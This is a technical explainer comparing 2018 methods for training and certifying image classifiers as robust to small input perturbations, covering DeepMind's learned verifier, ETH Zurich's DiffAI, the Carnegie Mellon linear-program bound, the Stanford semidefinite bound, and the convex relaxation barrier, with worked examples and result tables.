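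The verifier network's mistakes don't endanger the guarantee, because the formula for ζ turns any output into a valid bound. If the verifier predicts 0.4 for the example network instead of 0.5, the bound on the ReLU sum is 3.2 instead of 3. A prediction of 1 gives 6, which is useless but still above the true maximum of 2. Nobody has to check how well the verifier generalizes to new images.

Dvijotham and colleagues argue that a network could not have been used to predict the variables of the Carnegie Mellon dual, because they have to satisfy constraints that the network's approximate output would violate. That seems too strong. Kolter and Wong's backward pass leaves only the α values free. These have to lie between 0 and 1, which a network can guarantee by ending in a sigmoid, so DeepMind's version was only more convenient in this respect.

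Their account of why the Carnegie Mellon method was slow is also slightly inaccurate. They wrote that it solves an optimization problem for every training example, but Kolter and Wong set α by a formula and spent most of the computation on the ranges of the hidden neurons. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe the difference better in a later DeepMind paper, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They explain that the Carnegie Mellon group fixed the dual variables and worked to get tight ranges, while DeepMind fixed the ranges and worked on the dual variables.

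DeepMind got its ranges from interval arithmetic, which takes very little computation. If the values entering a linear layer lie within a distance r of a center m, coordinate by coordinate, the values leaving it lie within |W|r of Wm + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix products per layer, whereas the Carnegie Mellon method sent roughly 900 vectors through its MNIST network for each image.

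### Results in May

The predictor had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 ReLUs, similar to the Carnegie Mellon network. Dvijotham and colleagues found that they had to raise the radius gradually from zero to its final value during the first half of training. They compared the result with ordinary training, adversarial training and Kolter and Wong's published figures.

| Dataset | ε | Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
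|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.77% | 52.94% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Carnegie Mellon | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Learned verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Ordinary | 6.57% | 87.45% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Carnegie Mellon | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
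| SVHN | 0.01 | Learned verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Ordinary | 26.27% | 99.99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Learned verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

Where the certified error is 100%, the bound failed on every image, but the adversarially trained networks were probably far more robust than that.

Training was fast. On MNIST, the method matched Kolter and Wong's result in 6 minutes and reached its own best in 20, while Kolter and Wong had needed 5 hours on a weaker GPU. Dvijotham and colleagues estimate a speedup of about 25 times after allowing for the hardware. Checking the trained MNIST network was also fast, taking 15 milliseconds per image to get a nearly optimal bound. Adversarially trained networks were much harder to check. The team could get no useful bounds for convolutional ones. Smaller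 ones, trained with a penalty on the weights to make them easier to verify, still had weaker bounds at every time limit.

The certified errors on MNIST, 4.44% for DeepMind and 5.82% for Carnegie Mellon, may overstate DeepMind's lead. The true worst-case error of Kolter and Wong's network was only 4.38%, and that of DeepMind's is between 2.87% and 4.44%, so DeepMind's network may be clearly more robust or practically the same. Training details probably mattered as well. When Wong and colleagues retrained the small Carnegie Mellon network with its exact bound, also raising the radius gradually, they got a clean error of 1.26% and a certified error of 4.48%, almost the same as DeepMind's.

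The SVHN comparison is less even. DeepMind cropped the images to 28 by 28 pixels, and its ordinary network had a clean error of 6.57%, against 16.01% for Carnegie Mellon's, so some of its advantage existed before any certified training. The figure of 37.56% also required further verification after training. Without it, using only the multipliers that the verifier network predicted, the certified error was 41.52%, slightly worse than Carnegie Mellon's 40.67%. The guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy on this dataset, where the adversarially trained network had less than half the certified network's clean error and did much better against PGD.

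The clearest advance was on CIFAR-10, where the bound on adversarial error fell from about 80% at ε = 2/255 in March to 73.33% at nearly four times that radius. But the network misclassified more than half of the unaltered images. A much larger adversarially trained network had an error of 12.7% on unaltered images and 54.2% under PGD, with no guarantee against other attacks.

### How much the learned verifier contributed

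Dvijotham and colleagues tried three designs for the verifier network. The constant verifier always outputs zero, which disconnects the layers and leaves plain interval arithmetic. The direct verifier predicts each layer's multipliers from only that layer's values and the label. The backward–forward verifier passes information from the scores down to the input and then back up, because each term of the dual depends on the multipliers of neighboring layers. All the errors below were measured with κ = 1, using the predicted multipliers without further optimization.

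| Verifier network | MNIST, certified | SVHN, certified | SVHN, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.00% | 45.92% | 24.80% | 72.21% |
| Direct | 4.44% | 42.93% | 22.50% | 70.79% |
| Backward–forward | 4.72% | 41.52% | 16.59% | 71.36% |

*A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* calls the gain over setting every multiplier to zero, which reduces the dual bound to interval arithmetic, "surprisingly small". On MNIST, interval arithmetic alone had a lower certified error than Kolter and Wong had published, although it is the loosest bound that any of these groups used. This result also shows that the March verifier was closer to a training method than its running time suggests, because setting its multipliers to zero would have given the team a fast, differentiable bound. There was little reason, though, to expect such a crude bound to work.

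Training can bring a loose bound closer to a tighter one, as a change to the example network shows. If the weight of $x_2$ is t instead of 1, the ReLU sum becomes ReLU(x₁ + t x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − t x₂). For any t between 0 and 1, the true maximum is still 2. The bound is 2 + 2t with zero multipliers and 2 + t with multipliers of 1/2. Training on either bound pushes t down, which shrinks the gap between them. Later in 2018, the DeepMind group dropped the learned multipliers and got better results with carefully tuned interval training.

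The multipliers still affect how far the network has to change. With the constant at −2.7, interval arithmetic certifies the input only once t is below 0.35, while multipliers of 1/2 certify it once t is below 0.7. A predictor with a good verifier network can therefore rely more on $x_2$. That may be why the largest improvement in the table is in clean error, which fell on SVHN from 24.80% with the constant verifier to 16.59% with the backward–forward verifier.

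## How did ETH Zurich train networks with abstract interpretation?

The ETH Zurich group came to the problem from program analysis, where researchers prove facts about every possible run of a program. In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) gave many such proofs a common theory. Their analyzer runs the program on a description of a set of inputs instead of on one input at a time. The description can be as simple as an interval for each variable. At each step, a rule uses the description of the input values to compute a description of the output values. The result must include every value that can occur, though it may also include values that never do.

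Suppose a program computes 2x − x for some x between 0 and 1. Interval rules give a range of 0 to 2 for 2x, and then −1 to 2 for the result, although the result always lies between 0 and 1. The computed range is correct but wider than necessary, because the intervals do not record that both terms come from the same x.

The available descriptions form an abstract domain, and the rule for a step is its abstract transformer. If γ(a) is the set of values that a description a stands for, the transformer $f^\#$ of a step f is sound when

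$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma\big(f^\#(a)\big).$$

A chain of sound steps is also sound, so the analysis only requires a sound transformer for each type of layer. Much of Cousot and Cousot's theory deals with loops, where the analyzer needs a description that holds however many times the loop repeats. A feedforward network has no loops, so a single pass from input to scores is enough.

### AI2

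At each ReLU, the group's verifier, AI2, split the set of possible values in two where the ReLU's input is zero. It left the active part unchanged, set the ReLU's value to zero in the inactive part, and enclosed both results in one new shape. The user could choose the kind of shape. Gehr and colleagues compare the shapes using four points in the plane. Their box around the points contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, their zonotope (a kind of symmetric polyhedron) contains seven, and their general polyhedron contains five. But polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks, so most of the experiments used boxes and zonotopes.

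Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with six limits on how much an attacker could brighten the pixels. On a convolutional MNIST network, AI2 proved 80% of the images safe with zonotopes and none with boxes at the limits 0.025 and 0.045. It took up to a minute and a half for this network and up to an hour for the CIFAR-10 network. On a fully connected MNIST network of 1,800 neurons, a version that tracked up to 64 zonotopes at once proved 45 of the 60 properties (one for each image and limit). Reluplex, given an hour for each property, proved none and disproved some.

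They also measured how far AI2 could certify 20 images in the direction of a single-step gradient attack. The average distance was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for one trained against PGD. This guarantee is much weaker than one for the whole ℓ∞ box because it covers only a line of inputs.

AI2 was unsuitable for training, mainly because of how it treated the ReLU. Cutting a zonotope at one neuron can change the limits on error terms that other neurons share, so AI2 had to process the neurons one after another. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, a later paper from the same group, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) call this step slow and imprecise, and blame the operation that joins the two parts of the cut zonotope. Training would also have needed the gradient of the result with respect to the weights. Mirman and colleagues believed their training system, DiffAI,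 was the first to apply automatic differentiation to abstract interpretation.

### Boxes, zonotopes and hybrids

DiffAI describes the possible values in a layer by a center and some error terms. In the Box domain, each neuron has its own center and radius. If m and r are the vectors of centers and radii for p neurons, the description stands for the set

$$\{\,m + r\odot\beta \;:\; \beta\in[-1,1]^p\,\},$$

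where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Every neuron can vary within its interval whatever the others do. This is interval arithmetic, which DeepMind had used to find its ranges. It later became known as interval bound propagation, and *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) treats the two names as equivalent.

A zonotope lets neurons share error terms. It stands for the set

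$$\{\,m + Ee \;:\; e\in[-1,1]^k\,\},$$

where the matrix E has a row for each neuron and a column for each of the k error terms. Geometrically, it is a cube that a linear map has stretched, tilted or flattened. For an image, E starts as ε times the identity matrix, with one error term per pixel, so both domains describe the ℓ∞ box exactly.

The hybrid zonotope has both kinds of error, a private radius for each neuron and a set of shared terms:

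$$\{\,m + r\odot\beta + Ee \;:\; \beta\in[-1,1]^p,\ e\in[-1,1]^k\,\}.$$

A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes the three parts as follows:

$$m \mapsto Wm+b, \qquad r \mapsto |W|\,r, \qquad E \mapsto WE .$$

The Box has no E, and the plain zonotope has no r. The step for E is exact because it keeps the signs of the weights, so errors can still cancel later. The step for r takes the absolute values of the weights, so errors cannot cancel.

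In the example network, the two inputs are the error terms $e_1$ and $e_2$. The zonotope represents the inputs of the two ReLUs as $e_1+e_2$ and $e_1-e_2$, while the Box only bounds each between −2 and 2. If the network added these two values without applying the ReLUs, the zonotope would give $2e_1$, which is at most 2, and the Box would give an upper bound of 4.

Plain zonotopes require a lot of computation in a deep network because each unstable ReLU adds a column to E. DiffAI's hybrid puts these new errors into r, so E keeps one column per input pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image. However, errors in r can no longer cancel. If two later neurons receive the same ReLU's output and the network subtracts one from the other, a plain zonotope can cancel the ReLU's error, but a hybrid counts it twice.

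### Rules for the ReLU

At each neuron, the error terms give a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the ReLU's input z. If the ReLU is stable, the zonotope rules are exact and either copy the neuron's row of E or set it to zero. If it is unstable, no zonotope can represent the bend at zero exactly, and DiffAI has four rules for this case.

The rule zBox keeps the range of the output, from 0 to u, and discards its connection to the network's inputs. With a new error term $e_{\text{new}}$, it writes

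$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{u}{2} + \tfrac{u}{2}\,e_{\text{new}} .$$

The rule zDiag keeps the connection. Because ReLU(z) always lies between z and z − ℓ, it writes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z - \tfrac{\ell}{2} - \tfrac{\ell}{2}\,e_{\text{new}} .$$

(In both formulas, $e_{\text{new}}$ can take any value between −1 and 1 that makes the equation true.)

In the example network, ℓ = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs. The Box domain and zBox both give the crude bounds from the first section, 4 for the ReLU sum and +1.3 for the margin. With zDiag the sum becomes

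$$(e_1+e_2+1+e_3)+(e_1-e_2+1+e_4) = 2e_1+2+e_3+e_4 \le 6,$$

which gives a margin bound of +3.3. A zonotope can describe every set that a box can, and more, yet here it gives the looser bound. The reason is that zDiag lets each ReLU output anything from −2 to 4, whereas the real outputs lie between 0 and 2. Keeping the connection to the inputs removed $e_2$ from the sum, but the extra range cost more than this saved.

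The comparison changes when the ReLUs are nearly stable. As in the Carnegie Mellon section, we can add β to both ReLU inputs and subtract 2β from the constant, which leaves the true worst margin at −0.7. The bounds on the margin are then:

| β | Box | zBox | zDiag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +3.3 |
| 1 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| 1.8 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | +1.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

At β = 2 both ReLUs are always active, so the zonotope rules are exact. The Box domain still gives +1.3 because it discards the relationship between the neurons in the first linear layer. Changing β therefore doesn't lower the Box bound in this network, so gradient descent has to change the weights, for example by making both ReLUs less sensitive to $x_2$. With zDiag, raising β steadily lowers the bound.

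The zSwitch rule chooses between zBox and zDiag at each neuron by estimating volume. One natural measure is the area of each rule's shape around the graph of the ReLU. By the formulas of Singh and colleagues, this area is u(u − ℓ) for zBox and −ℓ(u − ℓ) for zDiag, so zBox has the smaller area if the range is mostly negative, and zDiag does if it is mostly positive. The smaller area does not always give the better certificate. At β = 0.5, zDiag has the smaller area (6 against 10), but its margin bound is +2.3, compared with +1.3 for zBox.

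With zSwitch, a tiny change in the network's weights can switch a neuron from one rule to the other, and the bound may jump. zSmooth avoids this by blending the two rules in proportions that also depend on the estimated volumes. In the original example network, where the areas are equal, an even blend bounds the ReLU sum by 5. The hybrid domain has its own versions, hSwitch and hSmooth.

All these rules look only at one neuron's ℓ and u and rewrite only that neuron's output. A GPU can therefore apply them to a whole layer at once, which it could not do with AI2's successive cuts. The rules also consist of simple arithmetic. For the Box, the new center and radius are

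$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(m+r)+\mathrm{ReLU}(m-r)\big], \qquad \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(m+r)-\mathrm{ReLU}(m-r)\big],$$

so standard deep learning software can differentiate them like any other layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that this fails for polyhedra, whose transformers call a linear programming solver that provides no gradient.

### The training loss

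DiffAI treats the loss function as one more part of the network. It starts with a description of the box around a training image, passes it through every layer and then through the loss, and takes the largest value that the final description allows. Because every step is sound, this number $\overline L_\varepsilon$ is at least as high as the loss on any image in the box. Training minimizes a combination of this bound and the ordinary loss,

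$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\overline L_\varepsilon(\theta,x,y)\Big],$$

where λ sets the weight of the certified part. DeepMind's objective mixed the two losses in much the same way, while Kolter and Wong trained on the bound alone.

Training with the Box domain should take about three times as much computation as ordinary training, because the ordinary loss needs one pass through the network and the centers and radii need one each. This matches the measured times on CIFAR-10, where an epoch took 23 seconds with ordinary training and 74 seconds with Box training. Adversarial training with five PGD steps took 149 seconds per epoch and produced no certificates.

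### Results

Those times are for ConvSuper, a five-layer convolutional network with about 124,000 neurons and 16 million weights in its CIFAR-10 version. It was much larger than the networks that the other three groups had first trained for certificates. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mirman and colleagues trained the same design in different ways and certified it with hSwitch:

| Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
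|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 2.4% | 97.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1.2% | 1.6% | 88.8% |
| Box | 1.0% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Box training made nearly every image certifiable with no visible loss of accuracy. Of 500 test images, the Box-trained network misclassified 5 without an attack and 14 under a PGD attack, while 18 were either misclassified or lacked a certificate. PGD did not break the other four images, but they had no certificate, so their robustness is unknown.

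The PGD column is less informative because the attack was probably weak. The ordinary network's error was only 2.4%, while the Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind groups measured 82% and 53% for their own ordinary networks at the same radius. The architecture may explain some of the difference. A stronger attack might show that the ordinary network was far less robust than it looks here, but it could not raise the Box-trained network's error on these images above 3.6%.

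ETH's certified error of 3.6% is lower than DeepMind's 4.44% and Carnegie Mellon's 5.82%, but it comes from a sample of 500 test images, while the other two figures cover all 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for ETH's figure is about 2.3% to 5.6%, so its lead over DeepMind could be due to chance. ETH's larger network may also account for some of the lead.

The group also trained two networks with about 500,000 neurons each, at 93 and 142 seconds per pass through the data. Mirman and colleagues list 180 seconds for Kolter and Wong's MNIST network, which had only about 4,000 ReLUs. They took the other groups' times from the published papers instead of running the code on their own hardware, so the comparison is rough, but hardware differences could hardly explain a gap this large. Fast training did not guarantee strong certificates, and the group listed making deeper networks more provable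 as ongoing work.

### Training with one domain and certifying with another

The MNIST certificates came from hSwitch, although training used the Box domain. They are still valid because a certificate's validity depends only on the finished weights and the soundness of the method that checks them. The training domain affects how many certification attempts succeed.

The division of labor saves a lot of time. Checking 2,000 CIFAR-10 images took 40 seconds with hSwitch and 0.09 seconds with the Box. A single hSwitch pass over the 50,000 training images would take about 17 minutes, not counting gradient computation, and training needs many passes, whereas certification happens only once. A zonotope bound can be looser than the Box bound, as in the example network, so a user can run both and accept a certificate from either.

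Training with the Box domain occasionally failed. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, one fully connected network ended with a clean error of 91.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Mirman and colleagues call such failures unexpected and "very rare". The bound may have been so loose at the start that the easiest way to reduce it was to give every image the same output. DeepMind had to raise the radius gradually during training, which suggests a similar difficulty.

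Training the same network with hSmooth, a tighter domain, reduced the clean error to 15.6% but took 72 minutes instead of 10. Even then, zSwitch certified only 21% of the images. On the same dataset and at the same radius, Kolter and Wong's convolutional network had a higher clean error, 21.73%, but a certified error of only 34.53%.

Singh and colleagues later checked several DiffAI-trained networks with another zonotope rule, which chooses a slope between those of zBox and zDiag to minimize the zonotope's area. On the first 100 MNIST test images, they verified 97% of the robustness properties at ε = 0.1 for a network with 34,688 hidden units, taking about five seconds per image. The share fell to 79% at ε = 0.2 and 37% at ε = 0.3. For a similar network on CIFAR-10, they verified 50% at ε = 0.006.

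## Do the four methods compute the same bound?

The four methods compute different bounds. On ReLU networks, the Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind bounds have the same best possible value, and the ETH Zurich bounds belong to the same family. The Stanford bound is a different kind and can be tighter or looser than the others, depending on the network.

The methods do share a structure. All four groups included a sound, differentiable over-approximation of the worst-case margin in the training loss, though DeepMind did so only in its May 2018 method. Stanford's objective also fits this description, even though it adds a penalty on the slope bound to the ordinary loss. The group's hinge loss never rises by more than the margin does, so the sum is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, provided that the penalty has a weight of at least ε for each image.

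### Why two different duals have the same optimum

DeepMind's dual contains the true ReLU, but replacing it with the triangle from the Carnegie Mellon linear program would leave the bound unchanged. Each ReLU contributes the maximum of λ ReLU(z) − μz as z ranges from ℓ to u. This expression is linear in the pair (z, ReLU(z)), which lies on a line with a bend at zero. The triangle is the convex hull of this bent line, the smallest convex set that contains it, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

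Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the two optima agree for ReLU networks by checking the active, inactive and unstable cases. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) extended the theorem to other activations, including sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over non-overlapping windows.

The theorem assumes that both methods start from the same ranges ℓ and u and then find the best dual variables. Neither method solved for the best dual variables during training. DeepMind used a network to predict the multipliers, and Kolter and Wong set their α values by a formula. Optimizing α would also have been harder than optimizing DeepMind's multipliers, because the backward pass multiplies the α values of different layers together, which makes the problem nonconvex.

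A single ReLU shows how the formula for α can loosen the bound. Suppose the margin is −ReLU(x) and x lies between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0, and the linear program gives this value because the triangle requires the ReLU's output to be at least 0. Kolter and Wong's formula sets α to 1/2, which replaces that requirement with the weaker one that the output be at least x/2. At x = −1 the output can then be −1/2, so the bound is +1/2. Even the Box domain gives a tighter bound here, 0.

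Given the same ranges, the optimal linear program is never looser than the Box, because the triangle fits inside the Box's rectangle. The difference can be very large in a deep network. Kolter and Wong tried both on a small random network with four hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. One output could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85, and their convex set matched this range closely. Layer-by-layer intervals gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47.

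Their formula for α also connects their method to ETH's zonotopes, because a zonotope can exactly represent the resulting strip around each unstable ReLU. The ETH group's later area-minimizing rule uses the same slope, u/(u − ℓ), while zDiag had used a slope of 1.

### The same network under each bound

For the example network, the methods give the following results:

| Method | Bound on the ReLU sum | Margin bound | What the method ignores |
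|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | −0.7 | Nothing |
| Stanford | 2.41 | −0.29 | Which slopes occur at which inputs |
| Linear program (Carnegie Mellon, DeepMind at its best) | 3 | +0.3 | That the ReLUs cannot all reach their largest errors together |
| Box (ETH, or DeepMind with zero multipliers) | 4 | +1.3 | That the ReLUs share inputs |
| zDiag zonotope (ETH) | 6 | +3.3 | That a ReLU's output is never negative and never above u |

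Only the Stanford bound certifies the input, because this network happens to match its assumption that the margin rises at the steepest rate the network allows anywhere. The worst attack moves $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. Both ReLUs stay active throughout, so the margin does rise at that rate.

The Stanford bound's advantage over the linear program grows when more ReLUs are unstable. Suppose that a network has n inputs between −1 and 1 and n ReLUs, and that each ReLU adds up all the inputs after giving each a plus or minus sign. The first input always has a plus sign, and any two ReLUs agree on exactly half of the signs. With n = 2, this is the example network. The bounds on the sum of the ReLUs are:

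| n | Exact | Stanford | Linear program | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.41 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 16 | 40 | 40 | 136 | 256 |

Every ReLU's input ranges from −n to n, so each triangle allows an error of up to n/2. The linear program can add nearly all these errors together, but no real input makes every ReLU's output that large at once. The linear program's bound is $(n^2+n)/2$, while the Stanford bound is $(n\sqrt n+n)/2$.

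The ranking reverses for a network with one ReLU. Suppose the margin is ReLU(x), the nominal input is −5 and ε = 1. The input stays between −6 and −4, so the ReLU always outputs 0. The linear program and the Box both give 0, because they use the range of the ReLU's input and so treat the ReLU as inactive. The Stanford bound allows a slope of 1 whatever the input is, so it gives 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

Neither kind of bound is always tighter, as Raghunathan and colleagues also noted. The Stanford bound tends to be tight when many ReLUs are unstable and their errors can't add up, and the linear program when most ReLUs are stable near the image.

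### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues tested how much a better solver could tighten a loose linear-programming bound. They considered every method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex set containing its graph. This family includes the Carnegie Mellon, DeepMind and ETH bounds, but not Stanford's. No method in the family can do better than using the smallest convex set for each activation and solving the resulting problem exactly. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

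For a ReLU network, the smallest sets are the triangles, so reaching the barrier means solving linear programs. Salman and colleagues solved them for the range of every hidden neuron as well as for the final margins, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with Kolter and Wong's fast version and with an exact verifier that had an hour for each problem. Some of their results on MNIST were:

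| Hidden layers | Training | ε | True worst-case error | Certified, best linear program | Certified, Kolter and Wong's fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 500 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| Two of 100 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Two of 100 | Carnegie Mellon | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Two of 100 | Carnegie Mellon | 0.2 | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
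| Two of 100 | Carnegie Mellon | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the adversarially trained networks, the triangles cause most of the looseness. For the network with two hidden layers, solving the linear programs fully lowers the certified error by about 10 points but leaves it at least 27 points above the true error, a gap that no choice of α or of DeepMind's multipliers could close.

On the networks trained by the Carnegie Mellon method, by contrast, the fast version overstates the error by 7 points at ε = 0.3, and the triangles account for only 0.3 of those points. Training had nearly removed the error from the triangles, so almost all the remaining looseness came from the shortcuts that made training fast. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier need not prevent good certified training, since a method subject to it can still produce networks on which its bound is accurate.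 But the errors at ε = 0.3 are so high that a tighter bound would have little practical use there.

They also estimated the largest safe radius for ten MNIST images. On normally and adversarially trained networks, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius that the linear programs could certify. On networks trained by the Carnegie Mellon method, this ratio was below 1.5. PGD may have missed attacks at smaller radii, so these ratios are upper limits on how loose the certified bounds are.

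One way past the barrier is to look at more than the total input of each ReLU. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relaxed one neuron at a time, but they took account of the separate inputs that make up the total. In the example network, their method gives two inequalities that the triangles miss:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\le 1+x_2,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\le 1-x_2 .$$

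Both inequalities hold because $x_1$ is at most 1 and $x_2$ lies between −1 and 1. Adding them gives a bound of 2 on the ReLU sum, which is exact, so the input is certified. A triangle cannot express either inequality because it bounds the output using only $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a way to pick the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast algorithm certified more images than the best possible use of the triangles did.

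The Stanford group's semidefinite relaxation, published in November 2018, is also outside the barrier because it can represent interactions between the neurons in a layer. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied a modified attack problem in which the attacker must bring the network's output close to a chosen target. Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under fairly mild conditions, and explained why it is usually loose for several. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron.

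### Two networks certified both ways

The only direct test of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon bounds from this period used two networks with the same architecture, a single hidden layer of 500 units. Raghunathan and colleagues trained one on the semidefinite bound. Kolter and Wong trained the other on the linear-program bound. The results on MNIST at ε = 0.1 were:

| Network trained on | PGD error | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear-program bound |
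|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-program bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network gets a useful guarantee only from the bound used to train it. The linear-program bound certifies 1% of the images on the Stanford network, and the semidefinite bound certifies 7% on the other network. Both networks withstand PGD on most images, so the failures are largely due to loose bounds.

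The two small examples above suggest why. The semidefinite bound does not depend on which units are active near an image, so training on it does not push units to be stable. If many units stay unstable, their errors can add up in the linear program, as they did in the network with 16 ReLUs. Solving the linear program fully would probably not have helped much. On the adversarially trained network with one hidden layer of 500 units, doing so lowered the certified error only from 67.50% to 60.14%.

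The linear-program bound has the opposite effect on training. A unit that is inactive throughout the box adds nothing to the bound for that image, so its weights can remain large. The semidefinite bound still counts those weights, as it did for the single inactive ReLU. Kolter and Wong's convolutional MNIST network fits this account. Around an average image, more than half of the ReLUs in its first layer and about 90% in its third were always inactive. Nobody seems to have published the same counts for the two exchanged networks, so the explanation is only an inference for them.

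Both groups called the bounds complementary and suggested combining them. Running both on a finished network would have achieved little. An image is safe if either bound certifies it, but on the Stanford network this could have reduced the certified error from 35% to 34% at best. On the other network, the certified error could not have fallen below 22%, because PGD attacks succeeded on 22% of the images. To be useful, the bounds would have had to be combined during training.

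The semidefinite network was probably more robust than the Carnegie Mellon network, although its original certificate was weaker, guaranteeing an error of at most 35% instead of 26%. Stanford's November 2018 relaxation certified an error of at most 20% for the semidefinite network on a sample of 1,000 test images, while the Carnegie Mellon network's error under PGD was already 22%. The difference is small enough that sampling could explain it, but the semidefinite network seems to have been at least as robust.

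### Why the published error rates do not rank the methods

Each group's best-known certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.1 comes from a different combination of network, training procedure and certification method, so these errors are not a ranking of the methods.

| Group | Certified error | Network | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 35% | One hidden layer of 500 units | 10,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 5.82% | Two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 ReLUs | 10,000 |
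| DeepMind | 4.44% | Similar to Carnegie Mellon's | 10,000 |
| ETH Zurich | 3.6% | Much larger, with five layers | 500 |

Architecture accounts for most of the difference in certified error between the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon methods. On Stanford's architecture, the two methods differed by only 9 points, and the Carnegie Mellon method had a certified error of 26%. Switching to a convolutional network lowered that error by about 20 points. The Stanford bound could not handle the convolutional network, so the lower figure is evidence that the Carnegie Mellon method applied to more networks, which is a different advantage from having a tighter bound.

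Mirman and colleagues' figure is also lower because they certified their network with a tighter bound than they used to train it. The other groups' figures would fall too if someone certified their networks with a better method. For example, Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier lowers Carnegie Mellon's figure to 4.38%.

Training details also changed the figures by about as much as they differed between groups. Retraining Carnegie Mellon's small network with a gradually increasing radius later lowered its figure to 4.48%, close to DeepMind's. Kolter and Wong had already found that training from some random starting weights failed if it began at ε = 0.1, but worked if it began at 0.05 and the radius increased over the first half of training.

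Even "the Box bound" can mean different calculations. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) uses the same interval arithmetic as ETH's Box, but with a different loss and training schedule, and it merges the last linear layer into the margin calculation. Suppose a ReLU's output r ranges from 0 to 2, the wrong class scores r, and the right class scores r + 1. Bounding the two scores separately gives an upper bound of 2 − 1 = +1 on the margin (the wrong score minus the right score), while subtracting them first gives the true margin, −1.

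## Did the failure of earlier defenses push researchers toward proofs?

The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon groups both said they wanted proofs because of what they called an arms race, in which researchers kept proposing defenses that stopped the known attacks and somebody then found an attack that got through. Defenses that failed before October 2017 probably influenced both groups, and Stanford's method shows signs of this. The better-known failures of February 2018 came too late to prompt either group, though they may have influenced DeepMind.

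### Failures before October 2017

The best-known early failure was defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) trained one network, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's class probabilities instead of the plain labels. On one network, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to a reduction in the gradients that attackers use, which had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$. In hindsight, this reduction was a sign of gradient masking.

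Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack to correct for the altered scale of the network's scores. The attack then made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a wrong digit of the attacker's choice. A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported new attacks that succeeded every time. They also wrote that robustness could be measured either by proving that no adversarial example lies within some distance of an input, or by running attacks to see how close to the input they can find one. They considered proof much harder in practice and chose attacks. So more than a year before the Stanford submission, the people breaking defenses were already familiar with the idea of proving robustness.

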